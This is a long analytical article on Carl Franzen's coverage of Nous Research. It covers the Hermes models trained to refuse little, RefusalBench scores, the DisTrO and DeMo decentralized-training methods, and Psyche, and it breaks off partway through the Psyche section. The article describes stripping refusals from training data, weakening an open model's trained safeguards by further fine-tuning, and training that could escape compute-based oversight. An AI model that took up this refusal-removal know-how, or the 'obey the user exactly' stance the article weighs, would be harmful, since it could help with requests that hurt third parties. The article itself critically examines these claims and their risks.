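# Carl Franzen's reporting on Nous Research, decentralized training and less-restricted open models

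## Who is Carl Franzen, and what has he written about Nous Research?

Carl Franzen is the executive editor of VentureBeat, a technology news site that covers artificial intelligence for business readers. Between August and December 2024 he published four articles on Nous Research, a New York company that releases language models meant to follow users' wishes and refuse fewer requests than ChatGPT and its main commercial rivals. Nous also develops ways to train a model on computers spread across the internet, whereas the large AI companies use data centres full of closely linked processors. Both lines of work matter for AI safety, because a model that refuses little may help with harmful requests as readily as with harmless ones, and if training no longer needed a large data centre, governments would lose one of the easier places to monitor it.

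Franzen covered a wider range of subjects before he wrote about AI for companies. His personal site lists pieces for Talking Points Memo, Quartz, Lyft and Vice, including an investigation of the online campaign that stopped two American copyright bills, SOPA and PIPA. He was still VentureBeat's executive editor in late August 2026, according to *Recipe Card* (Gage, 2026). His subjects that year included AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own. *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026) describes a new version of one such program and what it offers companies whose employees would share it.

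When Franzen spoke to Waters for *PAN Press Pass*, a public relations firm's interview series, VentureBeat had a core staff of three and the team was writing at least one or two pieces a day. Much of his work was breaking news and product announcements. He wrote for chief technology officers and others who choose a company's tools, and before taking a story he wanted to know whether another business could use the product. In November 2025 VentureBeat described its readership in the same terms and added that Franzen "continues to drive news decision-making". *VentureBeat hires TechCrunch's Levy as ME* (Roush, 2025) attributed that statement to the site's founder, Matt Marshall.

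Franzen wrote his Nous articles as part of this routine. He covered the language model Hermes 3 on the day it launched. He covered DisTrO, a method for reducing the data that machines exchange while they train a model together, the day after Nous posted about it. When he described a larger training run for VentureBeat that December, it had about 57 hours left. At such times, nearly all the evidence comes from the company. Franzen could quote Nous's reports, email its staff and try its chatbot himself, but outsiders had not had time to repeat the experiments.

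### Five basic terms

Hermes 3 is a convenient example for the vocabulary that his articles take for granted.

Every large language model begins with **pre-training**, the most expensive stage. A training program runs a large body of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its prediction of the next word. After "The innkeeper poured the traveller a mug of", the model should give "ale" a high probability and "gravel" a low one. After pre-training, a model does little except continue text. If someone types a question, it may well produce three more questions, as though completing an exam paper.

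**Fine-tuning** is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it can turn a pre-trained model into one that answers questions. Nous made Hermes 3 by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, which Meta had already pre-trained. The Hermes 3 examples came to about 390 million tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Kowatek's *Nous Research launches toggle-on reasoning AI DeepHermes-3* (2025), a repost of a VentureBeat article on a later model. About 61% of them were general instructions, and about 6% were role-play and creative writing.

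Nous could do this because Llama has **open weights**. Weights are the numbers that pre-training adjusts. Meta publishes Llama's, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Franzen, like many journalists, tends to call such models "open source", which can mislead because a licence may still restrict their use. Meta's licence requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's approval before using the model commercially, and it prohibits some applications. For that reason, the article that Kowatek reposted described the later Nous model as "not fully open-source in the traditional sense".

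A **system prompt** is standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A game studio running Hermes 3 might write "You are a grumpy innkeeper in a medieval town", and the model would take that role with every player.

Suppose a player asks the innkeeper how to make a real poison. A **guardrail** is whatever keeps the model from answering. The studio can fine-tune the model on examples of refusals, add a line to the system prompt, or run a separate filter over each answer before the player sees it. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the trained refusals, and can weaken those with more fine-tuning. VentureBeat reported that Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech, did roughly this to an OpenAI model in August 2025. Nous co-founder Shivani Mitra told Franzen, in an exchange he published in VentureBeat, that some cautions he had seen in Nous's own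 chatbot came from the system prompt.

### Nous Research

According to co-founder Karan Malhotra, Nous started in 2022 as a group of volunteers who met on Discord, GitHub and Twitter and made their own versions of models such as Meta's Llama (Schwartz, 2025, *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup*). The group became a company in 2023, which Franzen used as its founding year.

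Lists of the founders vary. In his Hermes 3 article for VentureBeat, Franzen named Mitra, the computer scientist Jeffrey Quesnelle and a developer known only as Teknium, "among others". Wikipedia's *Nous Research* adds Malhotra, and in December 2024 Franzen also called the researcher Bowen Peng a co-founder. Wikipedia lists Quesnelle as chief executive, but Dillon Rolnick held that job by October 2026, according to *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses* (Dina, 2026).

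Nous's early work was mainly a series of fine-tuned models called Hermes. By the time of Hermes 3, people had downloaded the earlier versions 33 million times in total, according to Franzen's article. The group also published research, including YaRN, a method that lets an open model handle longer texts at lower cost. Citing Schwartz, Wikipedia's editors write that Meta and DeepSeek used a paper that Nous wrote with Diederik Kingma, a member of OpenAI's founding team. But Schwartz reported that Meta and DeepSeek had cited Nous's papers on extending a model's memory, and that Kingma worked with Nous on training across separate locations. If Schwartz is right, those citations don't show that either company endorsed Nous's training methods.

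Nous Research has always described its purpose in political terms. In late 2025 its mission statement was about advancing human rights and freedoms by "creating and proliferating open source language models" and supporting their unrestricted use. A year later the company had shortened this to a mission "to create and proliferate open access to intelligence". The passage on rights and freedoms is still further down the page, but the mission sentence no longer mentions language models, and an agent program is now at the top.

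Its funding followed a similar course. The company raised $5.2 million in seed money in January 2024, in a round that the investment firms Distributed Global and OSS Capital led together; Franzen took the figure from Nous's account on X. Schwartz put the total of its seed rounds at around $20 million by April 2025, when Paradigm, a venture firm that specialises in cryptocurrency, supplied almost all of a further $50 million. Much of the new money was to pay for computing power. At that point Nous had about twenty staff and planned to coordinate training through the Solana blockchain, a shared public ledger, with payment in cryptocurrency for people who lent their machines. (An article on the Hermes 4 models in VentureBeat gives $65 million as the amount raised in 2025, perhaps because its author counted some of the seed money.)

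In October 2026 Nous announced another $90 million in funding from investors including Nvidia, Samsung, Microsoft's venture fund M12 and Y Combinator. The Wall Street Journal put the company's value at $1.5 billion, as Dina noted, while Nous gave no figure. That valuation may not be comparable with the $1 billion attached to the Paradigm deal, so it does not necessarily show a 50% rise. The earlier figure was a "token valuation", which prices a project by its cryptocurrency tokens, and Nous had not yet decided whether to issue a token.

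This time the money is for Hermes for Businesses, a version of Hermes Agent for companies. In its project list, Nous Research dates the agent's latest release to 25 February 2026, the same month the program first came out. Hermes Agent runs on the user's own computer or server, keeps a memory of past projects, writes itself reusable instructions as it works, and takes requests through Telegram, Slack, WhatsApp and similar services. According to Nous Research's *Hermes Agent*, it is free under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Nous reports that people have cloned the program more than 24 million times and estimates that it accounts for about 2.5% of all the text that language models process worldwide. The clone count doesn't measure users, since one person or automated system can make many copies.

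The Hermes that Franzen wrote about in 2024 is a family of language models, while Hermes Agent is a program that sends work to whichever model its user picks. Nous has lately been promoting a model from the Chinese company Tencent for use through Nous's own portal. Someone can run Hermes Agent every day without using a Hermes model, so the agent's popularity is weak evidence of how many people use the less-restricted models.

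### The articles

Four articles are certainly Franzen's. Two more may be.

| Date | Subject | What the article reports | Franzen's byline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 August 2024 | Hermes 3 | Nous and the cloud company Lambda release a version of Llama 3.1 that users can shape to their needs; the largest size acts out amnesia when its system prompt is blank | Confirmed |
| 27 August 2024 | DisTrO | In a Nous test, machines training a model together exchange 86.8 megabytes per step in place of 74.4 gigabytes | Confirmed |
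| November 2024 | Nous Chat | Nous opens its first chatbot website, and Franzen finds some guardrails when he tries it | Confirmed |
| 2 December 2024 | A 15-billion-parameter training run | Nous pre-trains a model on machines in the United States and Europe and streams the progress live | Confirmed |
| Mid-February 2025 | DeepHermes-3 | A small Nous model reasons at length when the system prompt tells it to | Not confirmed |
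| August 2025 | gpt-oss-20b-base | Morris retrains an OpenAI model so that it behaves more like one fresh from pre-training | Not confirmed |

Wikipedia's references give Franzen's name and the exact dates for the two August 2024 articles and the December one. Other evidence is consistent with those dates. SiliconANGLE's *Hermes 3, a super-creative version of open-source Llama 3.1 AI model* (2024) also dates the Hermes 3 launch to 15 August. VentureBeat's DisTrO article describes that launch as "earlier this month", and the December article includes a screenshot with 2 December in its file name.

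The source for Carl Franzen's byline on the Nous Chat article is a colleague's later article. In March 2025, the colleague covered Nous's new programming interface for VentureBeat, which lets other companies' software call Nous's models. The piece quoted "VentureBeat executive editor Carl Franzen" from his coverage of the chatbot and said the chatbot had launched four months earlier, which would be November 2024. Franzen did not write the March article, though it can be mistaken for part of his series.

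The evidence that Franzen wrote the DeepHermes-3 article is weaker. Nous released the model on 14 February 2025, according to its project list, and the repost followed a day later. Neither the repost nor the summary in Fast Feed's *'Personalized, unrestricted' AI lab Nous Research launches first toggle-on reasoning model* names an author. The writer uses the first person and shows some affection for Nous, calling it "mysterious yet laudably principled". This sounds like Franzen's Nous Chat piece, which is poor evidence that he wrote this one too.

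The file name of the illustration in the gpt-oss-20b-base article contains "cfr0z3n", which looks like a play on Franzen's name. He may well have made the image, but that wouldn't show he wrote the article, since an editor at a site with three core staff could easily illustrate a colleague's story. The article appeared less than two weeks after OpenAI released the original model on 5 August 2025. Nous had no part in this project, but the article is relevant because, like the others, it deals with how much of a model's caution survives once its weights are public.

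Franzen's colleague Michael Nuñez wrote VentureBeat's August 2025 article on Hermes 4. It contains some of the site's most quotable lines on Nous and guardrails, so Nuñez's opinions could easily be credited to Franzen by mistake. Nuñez also covered the company's programming model the following January, in *Nous Research's NousCoder-14B is an open-source coding model* (2026). No article by Franzen has turned up on Hermes Agent or on Psyche, the Solana-based training network that Nous launched in May 2025, though either may exist.

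## How did he present the case for models that answer to the user?

Franzen reported Nous's conclusions about user control but little of the reasoning behind them. He opened his Hermes 3 article with a strange reply from the model. Nous explained its reasoning in a launch announcement and a technical report, both published in August 2024.

### Nous's argument

The argument starts from a complaint in Nous Research's announcement that many leading models refuse simple questions or "hallucinate an authority's form of morality". The company that runs a commercial chatbot decides what the chatbot will discuss, and users are stuck with that decision.

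Users want different things. A crime novelist and a worried dog owner may both ask how much foxglove is fatal, but an answer that suits one may not help the other. Nous called this the "unaddressed personalization problem". In Lambda's announcement, which Franzen quoted, Teknium said more bluntly that he had wanted a model that aligns with "you, the user—not some corporation or higher authority".

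Nous therefore holds that a model should follow its instructions. Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024) wrote in *Hermes 3 Technical Report* that their training data pushes the model to follow the system prompt and the user's request "exactly and neutrally", whereas commercial models may refuse on moral grounds. By **neutral alignment**, Nous means that the model takes its values from its instructions and adds none from its developer.

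A language model on its own only produces text, and people let it act by building applications around it. Teknium and colleagues therefore wanted guardrails in the applications rather than in the model, where they thought guardrails would close off lines of thought in advance. "For Hermes, there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime," they wrote, using George Orwell's word for the offence of thinking something forbidden.

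The argument is vague about who "the user" is. In the innkeeper game, the studio writes the system prompt and the player types the questions. If the studio bans talk of politics and the player asks about it, the model can't obey both. Hermes 3 is supposed to adopt the worldview in its system prompt, so in practice whoever deploys the model has much of the control, and that may well be another company. Only someone who runs Hermes privately and writes both the system prompt and the questions gets everything Teknium promised.

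### How training makes Hermes steerable

Nous trained Hermes 3 in two stages. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on examples that each contain instructions and a good response. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability the model gives to each word of the response, given the instructions and the response so far. It ignores the model's predictions of the instructions themselves, so only the responses counted, which made up about 270 million of the 390 million tokens in the data. This gives the model practice at producing responses that fit the instructions.

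The choice of training examples matters as much as the training procedure. Nous removed refusals from the data, so the model had few, if any, to imitate. Besides the role-play and creative writing, the data included about 10 million tokens labeled "steering and alignment".

The second stage, direct preference optimization, uses pairs of responses to the same request and trains the model to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. This slightly improved the smallest model, but the gain for the two larger ones was negligible, so Nous kept their first-stage versions. The largest Hermes 3, the model in Franzen's headline example, was therefore trained to follow instructions by imitation.

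Suppose an animal-rights charity and a butcher each run the same model, with identical weights and different system prompts. The charity's prompt is "You speak for a charity that opposes livestock farming", and the butcher's is "You help the customers of a family butcher". A visitor asks each chatbot, "Is it wrong to eat lamb?" Because the responses in its training data matched the roles described above them, the model should give a high probability to an answer that begins "Yes" under the charity's prompt, while "Not at all" becomes more likely under the butcher's.

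In Nous's own example, a system prompt required Shakespearean prose. When the largest model counted the letter "r" in "strawberry", it answered "a trio", so the style changed but the count was still right. The lamb question is harder to reconcile with a theory of neutrality because its prompt changes the substance of the answer.

### The Hermes 3 article

Franzen covered Hermes 3 for VentureBeat on launch day. He thought its most interesting feature was "a shocking existential crisis when given a blank prompt". When the largest model was asked "Who are you?" without a system prompt, its reply described it looking around in confusion, putting its hands to its head and saying it could remember nothing.

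He quoted Nous's explanation at length. Nous had trained all three sizes, with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on the same data and in much the same way, and had seen the amnesia only in the largest. It inferred a threshold somewhere above 70 billion, "an emergence of scale". Franzen then wrote in his own voice that the behaviour showed the potential challenges of scaling models beyond certain thresholds.

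A simpler explanation is that Nous had trained Hermes to play whatever character its system prompt describes, and here the prompt described nobody. A character with no name, past or surroundings is easy to write as someone with amnesia, a stock figure in fiction. The reply also has stage directions between asterisks, as in online role-play. In their report, Teknium and colleagues similarly attributed the empty-prompt behaviour to the model's sensitivity to its system prompt.

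Later evidence also counts against a threshold. Nous Research edited its announcement after users reproduced the amnesia in smaller models, though less often the smaller the model. That pattern suggests that the behaviour increases gradually with size, perhaps because larger models are better at staying in a role, even an empty one. Nous also changed its description of the behaviour from spiralling into "deep existential crises", the wording Franzen quoted, to collapsing into role-playing. Training the model again without the role-play examples could settle the matter, but the technical report doesn't include that comparison.

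Franzen could not have known on launch day what users would find later. But when VentureBeat corrected how the article identified Teknium, it left in the statement that smaller versions did not show the behaviour.

Much of the rest came from the two companies launching the model. "Unlocked, uncensored" and "highly steerable" are Nous's words, which Franzen used without quotation marks. He called leading commercial models "rigid and difficult to adapt", which is close to Nous's complaint that they lack flexibility. He praised the "remarkable results" of Lambda's rented computers and quoted Quesnelle on how easy they were to use. He also wrote that the training ran on eight linked machines, while the technical report gives sixteen for the largest model and six for the others.

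Franzen acknowledged that Hermes 3 was behind some of the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. He added that it did best among open models, including Llama 3.1, and illustrated this with a chart from Lambda. In Nous's own table, though, the largest Hermes beat Meta's chat version of Llama on only nine of seventeen tests and lost on the other eight. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, it scored 54.1 to Llama's 63.5.

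Nous advertises Hermes 3 as following instructions exactly, but the model scored below Meta's at all three sizes on IFEval, and at the smallest by 62.3 to 80.2. IFEval checks whether a response obeys instructions that a program can verify, such as a rule about every *n*th word. Staying in character is a different skill from obeying such rules, so the result doesn't refute the claim of steerability, but it suggests that "exactly" was too strong.

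Every quotation in the article comes from Nous or Lambda, and nobody in it disputes the case for an uncensored model. Nathan Lambert of the research institute Ai2 published an independent assessment a day later in Interconnects, *On Nous Hermes 3 and classifying a "frontier model"*. He reported that the smallest Hermes was "substantially behind" Meta's equivalent in Ai2's tests. He soon had to correct some of his criticism of Nous's documentation, and the two groups were still trying to agree on a testing method. Lambert also welcomed less-restricted models as a way to study the limits of language models in public, and he expected Hermes 3 to be popular for role-play.

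A launch-day reporter can't wait for such tests. But a critic could have said whether guardrails belong in the model or in the application without access to the model. Franzen embedded the technical report but didn't discuss its passage on guardrails, and his readers never learned that Nous had taken a position on this. The Decoder's *Nous Research's new Hermes 3 AI models promise high controllability* was much shorter and also had no critic, yet it had "latent thoughtcrime" in the headline.

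### The DeepHermes-3 article

Franzen may not have written the DeepHermes-3 article that Kowatek reposted. Its writer called Nous "laudably principled" but didn't say which principles deserve the praise or what objections there might be to them.

The article is better on the model itself. DeepHermes-3 has 8 billion parameters and can either answer at once or first write out a long chain of reasoning. A system prompt that begins "You are a deep thinking AI" turns on the reasoning by telling the model to deliberate before it answers. This prompt works much like the innkeeper prompt, but it selects a way of working instead of a character. According to Teknium, Nous trained the model on about a million ordinary responses and 150,000 with written reasoning. Some testers found that the model stopped reasoning after the first exchange.

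Franzen also reported an unflattering result. DeepHermes-3 scored 67% on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, against 89.1% for a distilled model from DeepSeek, meaning a smaller one trained on the output of its large reasoning model, R1. In the next sentence he relayed Nous's reply that DeepHermes-3 was more of a generalist. He also reported that in sample conversations about AI and human consciousness, the model approached "an existential crisis". The model was of the smallest Hermes size, which is another reason to doubt the threshold in the earlier article.

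The writer's most useful observation was that Meta's licence makes the model less than fully open source. The licence also restricts using the model to train other language models and prohibits applications including surveillance and misinformation. DeepSeek, by contrast, had released R1 under the permissive MIT licence. The restrictions bear on Nous's larger argument because Nous wanted its models to be available for unrestricted use, and this one still carried a large company's rules about acceptable behaviour in its licence, if not in its training.

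### Does "neutral" describe the later models?

Nous Research used the same language in August 2025, when it announced its Hermes 4 models as "unencumbered by censorship, and neutrally aligned". Its main numerical evidence was a test called RefusalBench. Franzen's colleague Nuñez reported in VentureBeat's *Nous Research drops Hermes 4 AI models that outperform ChatGPT* that Hermes 4 scored 57.1%, against 17.67% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 17% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

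Nous built the test itself, listing 32 categories of request that leading models typically refuse and writing 166 prompts to cover them (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Hermes 4 Technical Report*). Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each response was a refusal. In most categories, a model earns points by answering.

The result is good evidence that Nous's training reduces refusals. Llama 3.1 405B, from which Nous made the largest Hermes 4, scored only 21.7. The comparison with commercial models is weaker evidence, because Nous deliberately chose categories that such models refuse. Even so, xAI's commercial Grok 4 scored 51.3, higher than Hermes 4 with its reasoning mode off (43.2).

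RefusalBench doesn't measure neutrality, though, since a model could answer every prompt and still slant every answer. A more informative test would be to put one political question to the model under opposing system prompts and compare how well it argues each side. Teknium and colleagues ran some informal experiments on steerability but did not score them. In one, they changed the label on the model's turn from "assistant" to "me" and, with a suitable system prompt, often got a more personal, peer-like voice.

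The scoring also reflects Nous's moral judgement about which requests a model ought to turn down. In three categories (harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide or self-harm), Nous reversed the marks, so that a model scores by refusing. Few people would object to that choice, but it means that 57.1% isn't strictly the share of requests that Hermes 4 answered. If the prompts are spread evenly across categories, about 16 of the 166 reward a refusal.

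In November 2026 Nous went further and released a model with an openly political purpose. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) presents a version of Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, that Nous trained "to reinforce Western values". Nous had seen Qwen refuse or deflect sensitive questions, or answer them in the Chinese Communist Party's terms. More broadly, Nous worried that the leading laboratories' models share a similar outlook and so could all fail in the same way at the same time.

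Nous fine-tuned Qwen to imitate answers from Inkling, an open model made by the American company Thinking Machines. Razzaq (2026) reported in *Nous Research Releases Arete-27B* that Nous used 29,236 of these answers.

To measure the effect, Nous wrote 803 prompts in seven categories: freedom of expression, state ideology, the state and the free market, education, data privacy, democracy, and the environment. Each prompt came with two to four facts from a dated source. Another model, Grok 4.7, judged the answers without being told which model had written them. It gave each answer a fact score from 0 to 5 and separately flagged any that adopted the Chinese state's account as its own. For each flag, it had to quote the offending phrase.

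| Model | Average fact score (0–5) | Answers flagged as propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling, the source of the training answers | 3.96 | 0.3% |
| Arete-27B | 2.98 | 0.9% |
| Google's Gemma 4 31B | 2.58 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.39 | 16% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, before Nous's training | 2.32 | 22% |

The fall from 22% to 0.9% is large, and Razzaq noted a larger one on freedom of expression, from 60% to 1%. The fact scores are harder to interpret because an answer gets 0 either for contradicting a required fact or for mentioning none of them. Arete still got 0 on 216 of the 803 prompts. Gemma's low score and near-absence of propaganda suggest that many models leave facts out.

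The premise also needs qualification. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of sensitive questions in several languages and found that some Chinese models readily criticise their government. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that American values persist in Chinese language models. So Qwen may have needed correction on certain political subjects more than new values.

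Some of what Nous did is compatible with neutrality, since a model that stops denying documented events becomes more accurate, whatever its politics. But the propaganda score counts only the Chinese state's line, so a model that repeated the US government's official account of everything could get a perfect 0%. The test can therefore show that Nous removed one bias, but not that the resulting model is neutral.

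Nous did not describe Arete as neutral either. It wrote that laboratories and researchers should keep making models "that align with their values and worldviews". In 2024 Teknium had wanted a model that put the user ahead of any corporation, but a corporation was choosing Arete's values. The two positions are compatible if users can choose among many such models or retrain them. But that is an argument for variety, and each model may still be as opinionated as the ones Nous complained about.

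### The person who didn't write the prompt

The most serious objection to Nous's argument would apply even to a perfectly steerable Hermes. Suppose a user asks for a convincing fake message from a bank to send to an elderly neighbour. Complying is neutral between the developer's values and the user's, but it favours the user over the neighbour, who had no say in the model's instructions. Following the user is therefore itself a value judgement, and it may harm other people.

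Nous's best answer is that guardrails belong with the organisation that deploys the model, which usually knows more about its users than the developer does. A bank testing its staff and a swindler might request the same message, but the deployer can check who they are, filter the answers and stop the model from sending anything. Nous did something like this as a deployer when it built some cautions into Nous Chat, which VentureBeat covered in November 2024. Nous can also argue that refusals do harm, in this case to the bank, and that a few companies' mistakes about what to refuse would affect everyone at once.

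This division of labour is reasonable when there is a deployer between the model and the user. It works less well for harms that text alone can cause, such as the message to the neighbour. It also depends on the deployer wanting the limits. Nous publishes its weights, so the swindler can download Hermes and become the deployer, and then nobody else can add the guardrails that Nous left to the application.

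## What did he report about training over the internet, and does it hold up?

Nous could fine-tune Meta's Llama, but it had far too little hardware to pre-train such a model itself. It hoped DisTrO would let it pre-train one on machines in many places, connected by the ordinary internet.

In his two articles on DisTrO, Franzen correctly reported that Nous had greatly reduced the data that machines need to exchange when training a model over the internet. But he overstated the reduction and gave too little weight to the other obstacles, chiefly the need for expensive processors.

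### Why the machines exchange so much

In the simplest kind of distributed training, every machine holds a full copy of the model and trains on different text. At each step, each machine computes a **gradient**, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight to improve the model's predictions. The machines share and average their gradients, then all make the same change. If they didn't share gradients, each copy would learn only from its own text, and the copies would soon differ.

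A gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights. For a model with 1.2 billion weights, that is about 2.4 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and machines exchange gradients thousands of times during training. Data centres use special high-speed links for this. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a model the size of DeepSeek V3 would take 5,000 years to train at 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed.

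### How DeMo reduces the exchange

DisTrO builds on an algorithm called DeMo (decoupled momentum optimization). **Momentum** is a running total of recent gradients, with older ones fading over time, and many training programs use it to smooth changes to the weights. Normally the machines share their gradients before updating it, so they all have the same momentum. In *DeMo*, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024) instead let each machine build up its own momentum and share only the most informative part.

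For machine *i*, each step goes as follows:

1. **Add the new gradient to the local momentum.** *mᵢ* ← *βmᵢ* + *gᵢ*, where *gᵢ* is the gradient and *β*, slightly below 1, makes older gradients fade.
2. **Select the largest components.** The machine cuts its momentum into blocks, typically of 64 × 64 numbers, and uses a discrete cosine transform (DCT) to rewrite each block as a sum of wave patterns. It keeps the *k* strongest patterns in each block: *qᵢ* = top-*k*(DCT(*mᵢ*)).
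3. **Subtract what it is about to send and keep the rest.** *mᵢ* ← *mᵢ* − *α* DCT⁻¹(*qᵢ*), where *α*, at most 1, sets how much of the selected part to remove.
4. **Exchange the selections and update the model.** Every machine averages the selections into *q̄*, converts the result back and changes the weights *x*: *x* ← *x* − *η* sign(DCT⁻¹(*q̄*)). Here *η* is the step size, and "sign" turns each number into +1 or −1. (The full rule also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.)

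The third step keeps small components from getting lost. Suppose a block contains 9, 4 and 1, and the machine can send one number. Ignoring the transform and the fading, it sends the 9 and keeps 0, 4 and 1. If the next gradient adds 2, 4 and 1, the block becomes 2, 8 and 2, and the machine sends the 8, which includes the 4 it held back in the previous step.

Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* compares the second step to JPEG compression, which uses the same cosine transform to discard fine detail from a photograph. The comparison is only partly helpful, because Peng and colleagues found that a random rotation of each block, which has no coarse or fine detail, worked slightly better. They chose the cosine transform because it was faster. The benefit probably comes from each pattern covering a whole block, so sending a few patterns adjusts many weights a little.

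In tests by Peng and colleagues, each processor normally sent 2,417 megabytes per step when training a model with about a billion parameters. With DeMo at *k* = 16, each sent 55 megabytes, a 44-fold reduction, and the model scored slightly higher on three standard benchmarks. That comparison used recommended settings for the standard method. When they tuned those settings carefully on a smaller model, DeMo did somewhat worse than standard training after the same number of steps.

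With DeMo, each machine downloads a selection from every other machine, so downloads grow with the number of participants. This limits any plan involving thousands of home computers. Peng and colleagues designed the method mainly for a small number of data centres.

### What the August 2024 test measured

Nous announced DisTrO before it published the DeMo paper. *A Preliminary Report on DisTrO* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) presents as its main evidence two training runs of a 1.2-billion-parameter model with the same design as Llama 2. Each run used 105 billion tokens and 32 Nvidia H100 data-centre processors, each holding the full model.

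| | Standard training | DisTrO |
|---|---|---|
| Data received per processor at each step | 74.4 GB | 86.8 MB |
| Time for the whole run | 17.1 hours | 19.8 hours |
| Final loss (prediction error, lower is better) | 2.449 | 2.373 |

Dividing 74.4 gigabytes by 86.8 megabytes gives the 857-fold reduction that Franzen reported. On a 100-megabit connection, the larger amount would take about 99 minutes to download and the smaller about 7 seconds. Over the run's 25,000 steps, the downloads would take almost five years at the larger size and two days at the smaller.

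However, the 74.4 gigabytes is an inflated baseline. It equals 31 × 2.4 gigabytes, as if each processor had received a complete gradient from each of the 31 others. Standard training software adds the gradients together as they travel between processors, so each processor receives only about twice the size of one gradient, or 4.7 gigabytes. With that baseline, the 99 minutes becomes about 6, and DisTrO cut the data received by a factor of about 54.

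The ratio of 857 is correct for the size of one machine's contribution, which fell from 2.4 gigabytes to 2.8 megabytes. The later DeMo paper reports data sent and data received separately. In one example with eight machines, data sent fell 128-fold but data received fell only 16-fold.

The 7-second figure also depends on a server collecting each machine's 2.8 megabytes and passing them on. Without one, each machine would have to upload 86.8 megabytes itself. That would take about 69 seconds at 10 megabits per second, the upload speed Franzen quoted.

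The test did not run over home connections either. It completed 25,000 steps in 19.8 hours, or one every 2.9 seconds, while the download alone would have taken 7 seconds per step on a home connection. Nous measured how much data DisTrO exchanges and calculated the rest. Yet VentureBeat's *This could change everything* said that powerful models "can now be trained outside of big companies, across the open web". Simon Willison (2024), a software developer who wrote about DisTrO on the same day, expressed a similar hope more cautiously, saying that thousands of home users might contribute to one project if "DisTrO works as advertised".

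Franzen made one mistake that understated DisTrO's results. He wrote that it suffered "a slight loss in overall performance", but the DisTrO model had the lower prediction error and did better on five of six tests. He may have misread the column headed "Final Loss". The actual drawback was that the run took 16% longer.

### From 857 to 10,000

The "10,000x efficiency" in the August headline refers to communication, as do all of Nous's multipliers. Readers could mistake it for a saving in money or computing power, but the processors still had to do the same calculations.

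The body of the article was more careful than the headline. Franzen gave the measured figure of 857, then quoted Nous's preliminary estimates of 1,000 to 3,000 for pre-training and up to 10,000 for fine-tuning. The headline used the highest estimate, which applied to fine-tuning and which no published results supported.

VentureBeat's *Nous Research is training an AI model using machines distributed* dropped the distinction in December, saying that DisTrO reduced communication "by up to 10,000X during pre-training". Franzen attributed this to a recent Nous publication, and Nous is partly to blame. In the introduction to its August report, Nous claimed a reduction of "four to five orders of magnitude", or 10,000 to 100,000 times, for both pre-training and fine-tuning. The report's results don't support that. The measured reduction was less than 1,000 times, and the projection for pre-training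 went no higher than 3,000. In the DeMo paper, the most aggressive setting for the billion-parameter model reduced communication about 700 times.

Nous Research kept using the larger range after the December run, giving 1,000 to 10,000 for "every step of a training run" in *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*. Franzen had already published the numbers he needed to question this kind of claim.

He reported several important caveats in August. Nous had not yet explained how the method worked and did not know whether the savings would grow or shrink in larger models. Under the heading "Still need good GPUs", he explained that DisTrO changes where the processors can be but does not remove the need for them. He left out Nous's admission that it did not fully understand why DisTrO worked, and its warning that its predictions about wider effects were "largely aspirational".

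### The 15-billion-parameter run

The December run was a much better test of training across long distances because it used machines in the United States and Europe. Oracle, Lambda Labs, Northern Data, Crusoe Cloud and the Andromeda Cluster supplied the hardware, which included H100s.

Franzen's article appeared before the run ended. Nous later reported that the run had passed 11,000 steps, that new machines had joined partway through, and that failures of individual machines had done no harm. These are useful results about reliability, but Nous's summary includes no test scores or comparison with a conventionally trained model, so it is little help in judging how good the model was.

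Franzen wrote that success would "prove that it is possible to train frontier-class LLMs" without expensive superclusters, but a model with 15 billion parameters was too small to prove that. Meta had already released one with 405 billion, 27 times as many, and, according to Nous, had built two clusters of 24,000 H100s for the project. A good result would still have been encouraging, though Nous had said it didn't know how DisTrO would behave as models grew.

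He also predicted that "even hobbyists" with consumer connections and processors could potentially train large models. The main problem is memory. DisTrO reduces the data sent between machines, but each processor in the August test still had to hold the whole model. A 15-billion-parameter model needs about 30 gigabytes for its weights alone at two bytes each, and training needs more for gradients and momentum. An Nvidia RTX 4090, among the best consumer graphics cards at the time, has 24 gigabytes.

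Peng and colleagues had acknowledged this in the August report, writing that consumer graphics cards could not easily train larger models unless someone combined DisTrO with a way to split the model between machines. Franzen noted that less specialised hardware needed further study, but only near the end of his article, after he had told readers about the hobbyists.

He also cited the involvement of Diederik Kingma, co-inventor of the widely used Adam training method, as lending the project credibility. Kingma co-wrote the DeMo paper, which describes his contribution as personal work from before he joined Anthropic. His involvement is a good reason to take the algorithm seriously, but it lends less support to the predictions about hobbyists.

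### Psyche and its first large model

A network of strangers needs more than a fast way to exchange updates. Someone has to decide who trains on which text, cope with machines that disappear, and catch participants who send bad results. Psyche is Nous's attempt to do this without a central operator. A training run works roughly like this:

1. A coordinator, which is a program on the Solana blockchain, waits until enough machines have joined.
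2. Each machine, called a client, downloads the current model from a public site or from other clients.
3. The coordinator supplies a random number that determines which text each client will use. The clients train and send their DisTrO results directly to one another. The blockchain holds only the record of the run.
4. Some clients act as witnesses. They confirm that the others' results have arrived and send the coordinator a compact proof.
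5. After a set number of steps, perhaps 500, some clients save the model. Machines can then leave or join before the next round.

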